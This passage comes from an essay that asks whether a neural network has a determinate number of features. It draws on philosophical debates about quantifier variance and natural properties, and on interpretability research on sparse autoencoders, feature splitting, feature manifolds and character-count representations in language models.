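Davidson's argument doesn't apply to Putnam's example, because the two logicians can translate each other. Davidson could respond that they have a single scheme and two ways of writing it down. Even if we accept this, the answer to "how many objects are there?" still depends on which way we use, and translating "seven" as "three" preserves the truth of the sentence but not the number. Davidson's argument works against the idea of schemes so alien that we couldn't understand them, but none of the four theses depends on that idea. Hirsch and Warren even start from the same principle of charity as Davidson.

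The same reply applies to dictionaries of latents. If researchers could translate every statement about a layer from one dictionary into another, that would be evidence that both describe the same facts, but the two dictionaries could still differ in size.

### The collapse argument

A different objection uses only elementary logic. Write $\exists_7$ for "there is" in the language that counts every sum and $\exists_3$ for "there is" in the language that doesn't, and suppose that both follow the usual rules of inference. Let $Sx$ mean that $x$ is a sum of other things. Then we can argue:

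1. $\exists_7 x\,Sx$, which is true in the language with seven objects.
2. $Sa$, where we use "$a$" as a temporary name for one of the sums.
3. $\exists_3 x\,Sx$, by the rule that lets us infer "there is an S" from "$a$ is S".

The conclusion is false in the language with three objects. It seems that two quantifiers that follow the same rules can't differ in meaning. If so, quantifier variance is false.

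Warren (2014), in *Quantifier Variance and the Collapse Argument*, replies that the argument is sound if it is about a single language containing both quantifiers, but that people who believe in quantifier variance can then accept its conclusion, since their claim was about separate languages. If the argument is about separate languages, it fails, because "$a$" is a name in one of them and the rule in step 3 belongs to the other. Hirsch and Warren give the example of a language like English except that "dogs" means sharks. We can agree that "dogs live in the water" is true in that language without agreeing that dogs live in the water.

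Sider (2023), in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, discusses a better version by the philosopher Cian Dorr, which avoids this mistake by comparing the meanings of both quantifiers from within one language. The meaning of "something" is treated as a function that takes a concept, such as being a chair, to a proposition, such as that there are chairs. Let $U$ be the function for a language in which every sum exists, and $O$ the function for a language in which only living things and partless particles exist, so that "there are chairs" is false. For any concept $c$, the argument runs as follows:

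1. Being $c$ entails being such that $O(c)$ is true, because $O$ follows the rule for introducing "there is".
2. Therefore $U(c)$ entails $O(c)$, because $U$ follows the rule for eliminating "there is": whatever follows from a thing's being $c$ also follows from there being a $c$.

The same reasoning with $U$ and $O$ exchanged shows that $O(c)$ entails $U(c)$. So the two quantifiers are equivalent after all.

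Although Sider opposes quantifier variance, he argues that its defenders can reject step 1. Speakers of the larger language believe that there are chairs and that "there are chairs" is false in the smaller language. So they think a thing can be a chair even though $O(c)$ is false. Speakers of the smaller language can make much the same point by saying that some particles are arranged in the shape of a chair although there are no chairs. The way they reason supports only the weaker rule that if some existing thing is $c$, then there is a $c$. They never break this rule because they never accept that any existing thing is a chair.

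Sider suspects that a related objection still works. Speakers of both languages can describe how the particles are arranged, and if there is one best way to describe this, the quantifier in that description would be privileged. Defenders of variance can answer that there is no single best way, but that moves the dispute from rules of inference back to whether the world's structure makes one description better than another.

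Even if the collapse argument succeeded, it would show only that "there is" has one meaning, not that "feature" has one criterion of identity. Someone who thinks that there is exactly one correct list of everything can still find cards, packs and suits on it, as well as several kinds of item in a network that we might call features. A count of features can therefore be relative even if quantifier variance is false.

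### The ugly duckling theorem

It may seem that we could do without privileged kinds, and simply let every kind count. A theorem of the physicist Satosi Watanabe shows what would go wrong. Suppose there are $N$ objects, and that every set of them corresponds to a property, namely the property of belonging to that set. How many properties do two given objects share? A set that contains both may include or leave out each of the other $N-2$ objects, so there are

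$$\underbrace{2\times 2\times\dots\times 2}_{N-2} = 2^{N-2}$$

such sets. This number doesn't depend on which two objects we picked.

Take two swans, $A$ and $B$, and an ugly duckling, $D$. Since $N=3$, each pair shares two properties:

| Pair | Shared properties |
|---|---|
| The two swans | $\{A,B\}$ and $\{A,B,D\}$ |
| Swan $A$ and the duckling | $\{A,D\}$ and $\{A,B,D\}$ |
| Swan $B$ and the duckling | $\{B,D\}$ and $\{A,B,D\}$ |

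We have a word, "swan", for things with the property $\{A,B\}$, but we have no use for the property $\{A,D\}$, which is being anything other than $B$. If we simply count shared properties, though, the swans are no more like each other than either is like the duckling.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, works through the consequences. For any two objects, $2^{N-2}$ properties belong to both, $2^{N-2}$ belong only to one, and $2^{N-2}$ belong only to the other. If we measure resemblance as the share of properties that two things have in common, it always comes to

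$$\frac{2^{N-2}}{2^{N-2}+2^{N-2}+2^{N-2}}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

Philosophers often state the problem for infinitely many properties. Lewis, for example, observed that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. But the problem also arises with finitely many properties, so it doesn't depend on infinity.

The theorem applies to the broadest definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues considered, on which any function of the input is a feature. For any two different inputs with ten yes-or-no entries, exactly $2^{1022}$ of the $2^{1024}$ yes-or-no functions return "yes" for both. On this definition, two nearly identical inputs share as many features as two inputs that differ in every entry. A researcher who says that a model represents two texts similarly because they activate many of the same features must therefore be counting only some of these functions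 as features, or giving some more weight than others.

It isn't easy to shorten the list in a principled way. Blumson tests several attempts. If we keep only the properties that something actually has, every pair still scores one third. If we keep only the most specific properties, those that we can't obtain by joining others with "or", two different things never share any, so every pair scores zero. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties formed with "and", provided that something has them, but ruled out those formed with "or" or "not". These rules leave each thing with only one property. Suppose that an object has two properties, $a$ and $b$, and therefore also has the property "$a$ and $b$". Since $a$ is logically equivalent to "$a$, or both $a$ and $b$", which is formed with "or", the rules exclude $a$ unless $a$ and "$a$ and $b$" are the same property. The same reasoning applies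 to $b$, so $a$ and $b$ must be the same property too.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to those formed with "and" than to those formed with "or". This gives sensible results in finite cases, though he admits that problems remain when there are infinitely many properties. In the example above, if we give being a swan a large weight and the other properties small ones, the two swans resemble each other most. We could equally well favour $\{B,D\}$ and make the second swan most like the duckling. The theorem shows that we need weights, but not where they should come from. Nelson Goodman, who made the three-object case famous, thought that the weights express how important the properties are to us, while Lewis thought that they reflect how natural the properties are.

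### Natural properties and the structure of the world

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis accepted that there is a property for every set of things, but held that a small minority are perfectly natural. Things that share a perfectly natural property resemble each other whether or not anyone has ever compared them. His examples came from physics, such as the masses and charges of particles. Other properties are more or less natural, depending on how complicated it is to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

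Lewis also used naturalness to answer worries like Quine's about reference. If two interpretations of a language fit people's behaviour equally well, Lewis held that the correct one is whichever assigns more natural meanings to their words. "Rabbit" then refers to rabbits and not to a gerrymandered set of proxies, because rabbits form a more natural kind.

In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider extended this idea from properties to the whole vocabulary of a description, including "there is". He imagines a universe full of fluid, one half red and the other half blue. Its inhabitants ignore the boundary between the colours and divide the universe along a diagonal, with a different word for the things on each side. Everything they say with these words may be true, yet they seem to be missing something, because the real division lies elsewhere. According to Sider, a good description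 must match the world's structure as well as be true. If one meaning of "there is" matches that structure best, then it is the right one for asking how many objects there are. Putnam's two logicians could then have a real disagreement about which of them is using it.

Philosophers who want a weightier question than "what is there?" often ask what there is "in reality", or use a similar phrase. Hirsch and Warren reply that this question is unclear unless sentences with the phrase have clear truth conditions. If they do, we can again interpret each side charitably, so that each speaks truly in its own language and the two talk past each other.

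The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who just adds "really" to a question, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. Hirsch and Warren judge languages by which truths they can express. By that standard, the people in the fluid universe lack nothing as long as they can state where the colours are. Sider argues that we should also judge languages by how well their basic terms fit the world. Neither side has a neutral argument for its standard. Still, Sider's example is persuasive, at least for properties, because we can say what the diagonal division misses. The fluid changes sharply at the boundary between the colours and not at the diagonal.

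Putnam's world has nothing like that boundary. The three individuals and their arrangement are the same whether or not we count the sums, and we can't point to anything that either logician has overlooked. We should expect a privileged framework where some fact plays the same role as that boundary, but we have much less reason to expect one otherwise.

Lewis's physical examples don't transfer easily to networks. Blumson notes that ordinary things mostly don't resemble each other in the properties that physicists treat as fundamental. We can't learn from the charges of the particles in a computer chip whether a layer has one feature for dogs or a separate one for each breed. If some features are natural, something in the network's organisation or its training data must make them so.

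### The argument for relative feature counts

We can now state the argument that feature counts are relative:

1. A count of features needs a criterion of identity.
2. A network's weights and activations are compatible with several criteria that give different counts.
3. None of these criteria is better than the others by the facts.
4. So a claim about the number of features is true only relative to a framework.

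"Compatible" in step 2 means that we can use the criterion without saying anything false about any weight or activation. This is a weak condition. For the three directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the merging rules that give one, two and three features all meet it, because none requires us to misstate an angle. "By the facts" in step 3 excludes advantages that depend only on someone's interests. A coarse criterion may be better for a researcher who wants a short summary, and a fine one for a researcher who wants to remove one narrow behaviour, but neither advantage would make a criterion privileged.

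Step 2 is not enough to establish the conclusion. Many maps can be compatible with a coastline, in that nothing on them is false, and one may still be the most accurate. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, which the philosophical arguments can't establish for networks. Putnam's example shows at most that sometimes no framework is privileged. Whether a trained network is more like his three individuals or the two-coloured fluid depends on the network.

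Step 4 also needs some care, because frameworks may agree about a particular claim even if they disagree about others. We can allow for this by defining what it is for a claim to presuppose a privileged framework. Let $C$ be a claim about a network, and let $C_k$ be the same claim read with the terms and criteria of framework $k$. Then $C$ presupposes a privileged framework if

- the speaker puts $C$ forward as simply true, without stating or implying a framework; and
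- $C_k$ is true for some frameworks compatible with the network's weights and activations, and false for others.

A claim like this is true without qualification only if the facts favour frameworks in which it is true over all those in which it is false.

The claim "This layer has 3,636 features" meets both conditions, but "In this dictionary of 4,096 latents, 3,636 fired on at least one in a million test examples" does not, because it specifies what to count and how.

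The facts don't have to single out one framework for us to say without qualification how many features there are. For four directions at 0, 5, 90 and 95 degrees, a wide range of similarity thresholds gives two features, but requiring an exact match gives four. To say without qualification that there are two, we need only a reason to think the tolerant criteria are better than the exact one, and the wide gap between the pairs may well be such a reason.

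There are three ways to resist the argument. One is to deny step 2 and argue that only one set of features fits the network. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for some types of data, but the proofs depend on assumptions, for instance about how sparse the features are. If a critic asks why a feature has to satisfy those assumptions, the defender needs a reason besides the fact that they lead to a unique answer, which means arguing against step 3 as well.

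They can deny step 3 and argue that several criteria are possible but the facts make one better. Perhaps it identifies the units on which the network's later layers operate, gives the shortest description of the activations, or picks out units that recur in separately trained networks. Carnap and Sider would interpret each of these advantages differently. Suppose that one framework gives a much shorter description than its rivals. Sider could take this as evidence that the framework matches the structure of the network, whereas Carnap would say that it makes the framework advisable for people who want short descriptions. Their disagreement matters less in practice if the same framework also turns out to be best for prediction, explanation and changing the network's behaviour, since it would then be the right choice whatever our interests were.

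Or they can accept step 4 and deny that it matters. A train's speed is relative to a frame of reference, but speed limits still work because everyone knows they are relative to the track. Similarly, once a framework is fixed, a feature count can be as objective as the number of cards in a pack. Whether this is enough depends on how researchers want to use the count, and some uses may need a total that doesn't change with the framework.

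## Atomic features: composition, splitting and dimension

Chemists have identified 118 elements, and making a new compound doesn't add to the list. A network might likewise have a definite number of atomic features, which have no other features as parts, however many combinations of them a dictionary contains. A criterion that counts only atomic features would then arguably fit the facts better than one that also counts combinations. But sparse autoencoders don't reliably separate atomic features from combinations.

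### Three colours and three shapes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents coloured shapes. Each input is a circle, a square or a triangle, in red, green or blue. Suppose that the network has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, all of length 1 and at right angles, and that it represents a blue square by adding two of them:

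$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}.$$

An SAE with six latents can reconstruct all nine coloured shapes exactly, using one colour latent and one shape latent for each. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one latent for each combination. Its latent for blue squares points along $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$. That sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a latent with a unit-length direction needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct it.

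| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activities (the L1 penalty) | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary of nine. This doesn't depend on the right angles. One side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together, so reaching $x$ with a single arrow has a smaller penalty than reaching it with two, unless both point the same way. SAEs that directly limit the number of active latents have the same bias, because the single arrow needs only one active latent instead of two.

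Dictionary size matters because representing combinations takes more latents. An SAE with only six latents does better to represent colours and shapes separately, since latents for six of the combinations would leave it doing badly on the other three. With ten properties that have three possible values each, it would need 30 separate latents or 59,049 combined ones, but the penalty per input would be 10 for the separate latents and about 3.2 for the combined ones. A researcher who keeps enlarging the dictionary may therefore get more latents without learning anything new about the network. Other criteria, such as the number of bits needed to state the dictionary and encode the data, may rank the two dictionaries differently.

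The choice between six and nine resembles the choice between three and seven objects in Putnam's small world. The nine combined directions are sums of the six, and for these nine inputs we can translate between the dictionaries. The blue-square latent is active exactly when the blue and square latents are both active, and the blue latent is active exactly when one of the three blue combinations is.

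The resemblance ends with new inputs. Suppose the training data contained no green triangles, so the dictionary of seen combinations has only eight latents. The six separate latents still rebuild a green triangle exactly, because they include one for green and one for triangle. The eight can't, because they would need to subtract, for example by adding a green circle to a red triangle and taking away a red circle, and the activities of latents are never negative. If we leave out the SAE's constant offset, their best approximation blends the green circle, the green square, the red triangle and the blue triangle, and misses a third of the vector's squared length.

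The two dictionaries agree about all the training data but disagree about green triangles, so they aren't equivalent in Hirsch's sense, which requires agreement in all possible circumstances. Which dictionary is right about green triangles depends on how the network would represent one. If the network would add its directions for green and for triangle, the six latents describe it better than the eight, whatever we want the description for. In Putnam's world, no possible case could favor one description over the other in this way.

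Even if the training data contain all nine combinations, other inputs can distinguish the dictionaries, such as a patch of blue with no shape, or a set of squares whose blue varies from pale to deep while the squareness stays the same. A single latent for blue squares can't reconstruct all the squares in that set, because its activity changes the length of a vector but not its direction.

### Feature splitting and canonical units

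Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues make this idea precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it has no alternatives, leaves nothing out, and contains no unit that divides into smaller ones. A network with canonical units would have a fixed number of features.

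Feature splitting is a reason to doubt that SAEs find such a set. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues in which a small SAE has one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters, while a larger SAE has three, for letters, for digits, and for base64 that encodes ordinary text. But larger SAEs also have latents for things that smaller ones miss, such as the latents Templeton and colleagues found for particular chemical elements. To tell whether a larger SAE brings us closer to a complete list, we have to know how many of its latents represent something new and how many just divide up what a smaller SAE had already found.

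To find out, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with dictionary sizes that doubled from 768 to 98,304. They also used two existing SAEs for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the effect on the reconstruction error. Inserting latents is easy because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent. If the error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the sum now includes it twice.

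The team had too many combinations of latents to test them all, so it used cosine similarity as a shortcut. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold. Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent. Based on exploratory tests, the team chose a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. These thresholds are loose, corresponding to angles of about 46 and 66 degrees, but they are still far above chance. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle.

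By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Inserting all of them into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, roughly twice the increase in the larger SAE.

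A reconstruction latent has to replace existing latents, or the SAE will represent the same information twice. Leask and colleagues therefore linked latents from the two SAEs whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, and swapped each connected group as a whole. This is the rule that merges directions linked by a chain of matches, so the groups depend on the threshold. Some groups show ordinary feature splitting. In others, a single latent from the larger SAE resembles several from the smaller one, as we would expect if the larger SAE had replaced latents for blue and square with one for blue squares. Swapping a group nearly always lowered the number of active latents. The effect on error is less clear, because the main text reports that swaps lowered it on average, but an appendix reports that they generally raised it.

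The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. A large enough dictionary might still be complete, but there was no sign of this in the range tested. The average error fell with every doubling in dictionary size, from 2.72 for the smallest GPT-2 dictionary to 1.14 for the largest.

Two SAEs of the same size were much more alike, with 94% of latents having a counterpart by the 0.7 threshold. So training produces a fairly stable list of latents for a given dictionary size. This gives some support for uniqueness, but it doesn't establish a fixed number of features, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size.

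### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a large SAE are compounds, we should be able to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE whose data are the directions of another SAE's latents. They trained it to rebuild the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries from 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction.

One of the 49,152 latents represents Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents concern scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby divides into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that begin with R. A latent for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

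The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to test whether such descriptions are informative. The model wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. Then, for each of 1,000 random latents, it used the descriptions of the active meta-latents to pick out the latent from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the meta-latents indicate a latent's topic, but weaker evidence that they are its parts, because "scientist" and "Germany" would be useful clues even if the Einstein latent were an atom that happened to point in a similar direction to them.

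The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions. Six colour and shape directions would explain all the variance in the nine coloured shapes, so the Einstein latent and its neighbours do not break down into parts as completely as the shapes do. The other 45% might be noise, but it might also contain whatever is specific to Einstein. Most of the descriptions above also fit the immunologist Paul Ehrlich, who was also a famous German scientist with a surname starting with E.

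Comparing the meta-latents with an ordinary SAE of similar size gives better evidence for composition. Many of the 2,304 meta-latents closely resemble latents in the 3,072-latent GPT-2 SAE. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This result is significant because the smaller SAE was trained independently of the larger one, yet its latents work well as building blocks for the larger one's latents.

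The meta-latents may not be atoms, though. The researchers chose how many there would be, just as they chose the number of latents, and someone could train another SAE on the meta-latents to divide them further. We can't determine where to stop from algebra alone, just as we couldn't use it to determine whether "cat" and "car" were more basic than their mixtures. To call "Einstein" a compound of "scientist" and "Germany", we need a reason to treat those two as more basic. One such reason is that tens of thousands of directions can be built from the same few thousand, but this doesn't identify a lowest level.

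The two experiments show a conflict between completeness and atomicity. Small dictionaries leave out some information that large ones include, but many latents in the large ones seem to be compounds that help mainly by reducing the number of active latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atoms. In practical tests, such as predicting a text's language or sentiment from one latent, they found that the best size varied by dataset. They suggest trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, but suiting a task doesn't make a dictionary privileged.

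These results don't prove that networks lack canonical units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist. They studied two fairly small language models and no dictionary as large as the one with 34 million latents. Their methods don't identify canonical units or determine which dictionary size to use. Their explanation of the failure is also compatible with a fixed number of features. If sparsity makes SAEs combine features, there may well be an underlying set of features that a method without that bias could find.

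### Features with more than one dimension

In Leask's experiments, the candidate atoms are directions, which are one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some atoms need more than one dimension. They define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a list of $d$ numbers to each input on which the feature is active. Any two features could then count as one feature with more dimensions, so the definition needs a test for whether the parts belong together.

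To apply the test, we rotate and shift the axes in every possible way and divide the coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if, for some choice of axes, the probability distribution $p(a,b)$ over inputs meets at least one of two conditions:

- It is separable, meaning that $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent: $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$.
- It is a mixture, meaning roughly that $a$ and $b$ are never active on the same input.

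Latitude and longitude might be separable. Dog breeds might form a mixture if the network gives each breed its own axis and a text mentions one breed at a time. A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes makes it separable or a mixture.

This test supports the count of six for the coloured shapes if all nine combinations are equally common. Colour and shape are then independent, so they are separable. Colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, because no input has two colours, and shape is a mixture for the same reason. But if green triangles never occur and the other eight combinations are equally common, colour and shape are slightly dependent, and knowing the colour gives about 0.12 bits of information about the shape. Strictly, they then fail the condition for separability, although most people would still want to treat them as two properties.

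Real data seldom meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the strict test with two scores. One measures the least information $a$ carries about $b$ across all choices of axes. The other measures how often the feature is close to zero along some axis while it is active. The scores are useful for ranking candidates, but they make atomicity a matter of degree, so counting atomic features would require choosing a cut-off. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree may be subjective.

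Their best example of an irreducible feature is the days of the week, which language models represent as a circle in calendar order. A day's horizontal position on the circle leaves only one or two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. Unlike the axes for two breeds of dog, the coordinates can also be active at the same time.

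Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping the latents of existing SAEs. Their argument for why this works is similar to the one about the coloured shapes. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would usually be active, so training favours many latents that each cover a short stretch of it. These latents point in similar enough directions to form a cluster. The 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 included circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

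They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". When they moved its representation of the starting day to a different point on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation vector with an average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole vector. GPT-2 also has a circle for weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

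On this view, an SAE may contain many latents for a single feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied how many in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is a curve or surface, such as a circle, along which a represented quantity varies continuously. They trained SAEs of different sizes on points from a plain circle and found that more latents could cover it in shorter arcs, which they call tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew, and stopped improving only after dozens.

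Tiling can use up latents that might have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues model training as an allocation problem. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ the number of latents it receives and $L_i(n_i)$ the remaining loss when it occurs. The SAE should then minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $N$ is the dictionary size. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and $N$ latents find the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$. Suppose that all features behave in this way and that their frequencies fall off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

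$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, ten times as many latents would find about 5.4 times as many features.

In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the manifold took up the other 97 million. The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which may be more realistic, the SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents early on.

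Tiling also makes it hard to say which latents are right. If a set of arcs covers a circle well, so does the same set turned by a few degrees. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that two training runs can produce different latents that describe the same geometry equally well. An SAE could in principle avoid this by using a small, fixed group of latents whose combinations cover the whole manifold. In practice, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two strategies, with some latents tuned to narrow ranges and others overlapping redundantly. They conclude that the basic units of interpretability should be geometric objects and not just single directions. If they are right, differences between dictionaries are weaker evidence about whether a network has a fixed number of features than they seem, since several dictionaries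 may be tilings of the same objects.

### Ten latents or one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, gives the most detailed comparison of latents with a manifold. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If lines can be at most 50 characters long, the current line has reached 42 and the next word is "aluminum", the model should start a new line, because the word and the space before it take up nine characters. The model has to work this out from tokens that contain no explicit information about their length.

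To do this, the model needs a running count of the characters in the current line. The team looked for the count in a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. They found ten latents that each respond to a range of positions in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line, and they overlap, so two latents are active at most positions.

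They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these 150 averages. Within the six dimensions, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve that resembles a helix when we look at only three of them. The ten latents mark points along the curve, and blends of neighbouring latents approximate the stretches between them, with slight kinks at the latents themselves. As a further tool, the team trained 150 classifiers, one for each possible count. The same representation of character count thus gives us four numbers:

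| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Latents tuned to character count | 10 |
| Dimensions needed for 95% of the variation | 6 |
| Curves | 1 |
| Classifiers, one per character count | 150 |

These numbers are compatible, just as "one pack" and "52 cards" can describe the same cards. They conflict only if we treat them as answers to the question of how many features the model uses for character count.

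Of the four, the number of dimensions is the least certain to hold for language models in general. In a replication with open models, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that three dimensions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in every model examined except GPT-2, where they account for 79%. Some of the difference from Claude may be due to the test texts, since the replication used a single line width of 150 characters and Anthropic used widths from 15 to 150. The number also depends on the cutoff chosen. T-Tech normally used three dimensions but allowed four for Gemma 2 9B, because the fourth raised the share from 93.9% to 97.6%. T-Tech also found banks of SAE latents tuned to different positions in the line, so these aren't unique to Claude.

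Experiments on Claude show that the model uses this representation. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues could also change whether the model started a new line by replacing the part of the activation vector in that subspace with the average for a different count.

The model then compares the count with the line width, which it represents along a separate curve. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other. Each character count then lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head responds strongly when the end of the line is near. A single head's output would be similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish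 all the values it needs.

We can also describe this step by listing how strongly each latent for character count interacts with each latent for line width, without mentioning curves. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions true, but find the list needlessly complicated and call the extra effort of understanding it a "complexity tax".

### Are the two descriptions equivalent?

We can state nearly the same facts using the latents as using the curve. We can roughly work out how active each of the ten latents will be from a position on the curve, and we can recover the position from their activities. Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten activities completely describe the model's representation of character count, apart from reconstruction error. By the standard Hirsch and Warren apply to languages, the two descriptions would be almost on a par.

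But the curve explains things that a list of latents doesn't. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, more distant ones in partly opposite directions, and still more distant ones in slightly similar directions again. In the list, these similarities are unconnected, but they all arise because the model has to fit a strongly curved line into a few dimensions, which makes the line ripple. The curve also replaces a table of interactions with a rotation that works for any line width. After finding one head that rotates the curves, the team used this picture to predict, correctly, that there would have to be others.

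The latents have advantages too. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the character count without them, and failed because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They learned from the latents what to look for. A curve is also easy to study only when we know which quantity varies along it. For the part of the task where the model guesses the next word, they had no geometric description and relied on latents alone.

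For character count, Sider's view seems more plausible than Carnap's: the curve matches the structure of this part of the network, because its advantages aren't all matters of convenience. The curve description led to a correct prediction about attention heads that nobody had yet found, and the prediction's correctness doesn't depend on what the researchers wanted from the description. This doesn't show that curves are the right units throughout the network.

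Another reason to doubt that the descriptions are equivalent is that they have different factual implications. If the model represents a quantity along a continuous curve, then the points on the curve between the latents stand for intermediate values. A list of separate states doesn't imply this, so researchers can test which description is right.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, did this for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early on Monday" move the representation of Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta's team found only small shifts in the same directions in the model Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time,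 such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They next gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the representation of the day halfway towards the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the representation the same distance in a direction outside the circle, which they derived from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not in the positions between weekdays on the circle.

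Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce representations between the two days either. The representation stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the uncertainty increased. When the researchers moved the representation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the seven days of the week behave like separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

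Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. The output changes in steps partly because there are seven separate weekday tokens, though some of the pattern remained when they removed those tokens from the measurements. They also studied only one manifold in detail, and it represents a concept that already has seven separate values. Still, "a ring" and "seven states" turned out to be substantively different descriptions of the manifold.

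The day of the week may still be a single variable with seven values rather than seven features, just as a traffic light is one light with three states. Engels's test still gives a reason to treat the day of the week as one unit, since its two coordinates don't separate. But we now think of that unit as having gaps where the continuous description had intermediate values.

Character count seems to be different, because the average activations for the 150 counts lie in order all along the curve, including between the ten latents, so real inputs occupy the intermediate points. The model can't distinguish all 150 values precisely, as classifiers trained on its activations are typically off by about five characters, but nothing suggests that it has just ten states, one for each latent. The continuous description fits the data better, and the number ten needs another explanation.

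But the ten latents are not arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes contained latents with very similar ranges, and they call this division of the curve "in some sense canonical". They suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, gives the latents a fixed place to begin. A circle has no such starting point, which may be why its tilings can be rotated. There was still some feature splitting, with three latents covering the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters but responding differently depending on the width of the line. If all the dictionaries divide the curve in much the same way, this kind of training treats the curve consistently. The ten stretches would be the network's own units only if the model also treated them as separate, and its smooth progression from one count to the next suggests that it doesn't.

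## Uniqueness: when the data determine one set of features

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, but many sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors. Suppose that we put the directions into the columns of a matrix $D$ and their activities into a list $c$, so that $x = Dc$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

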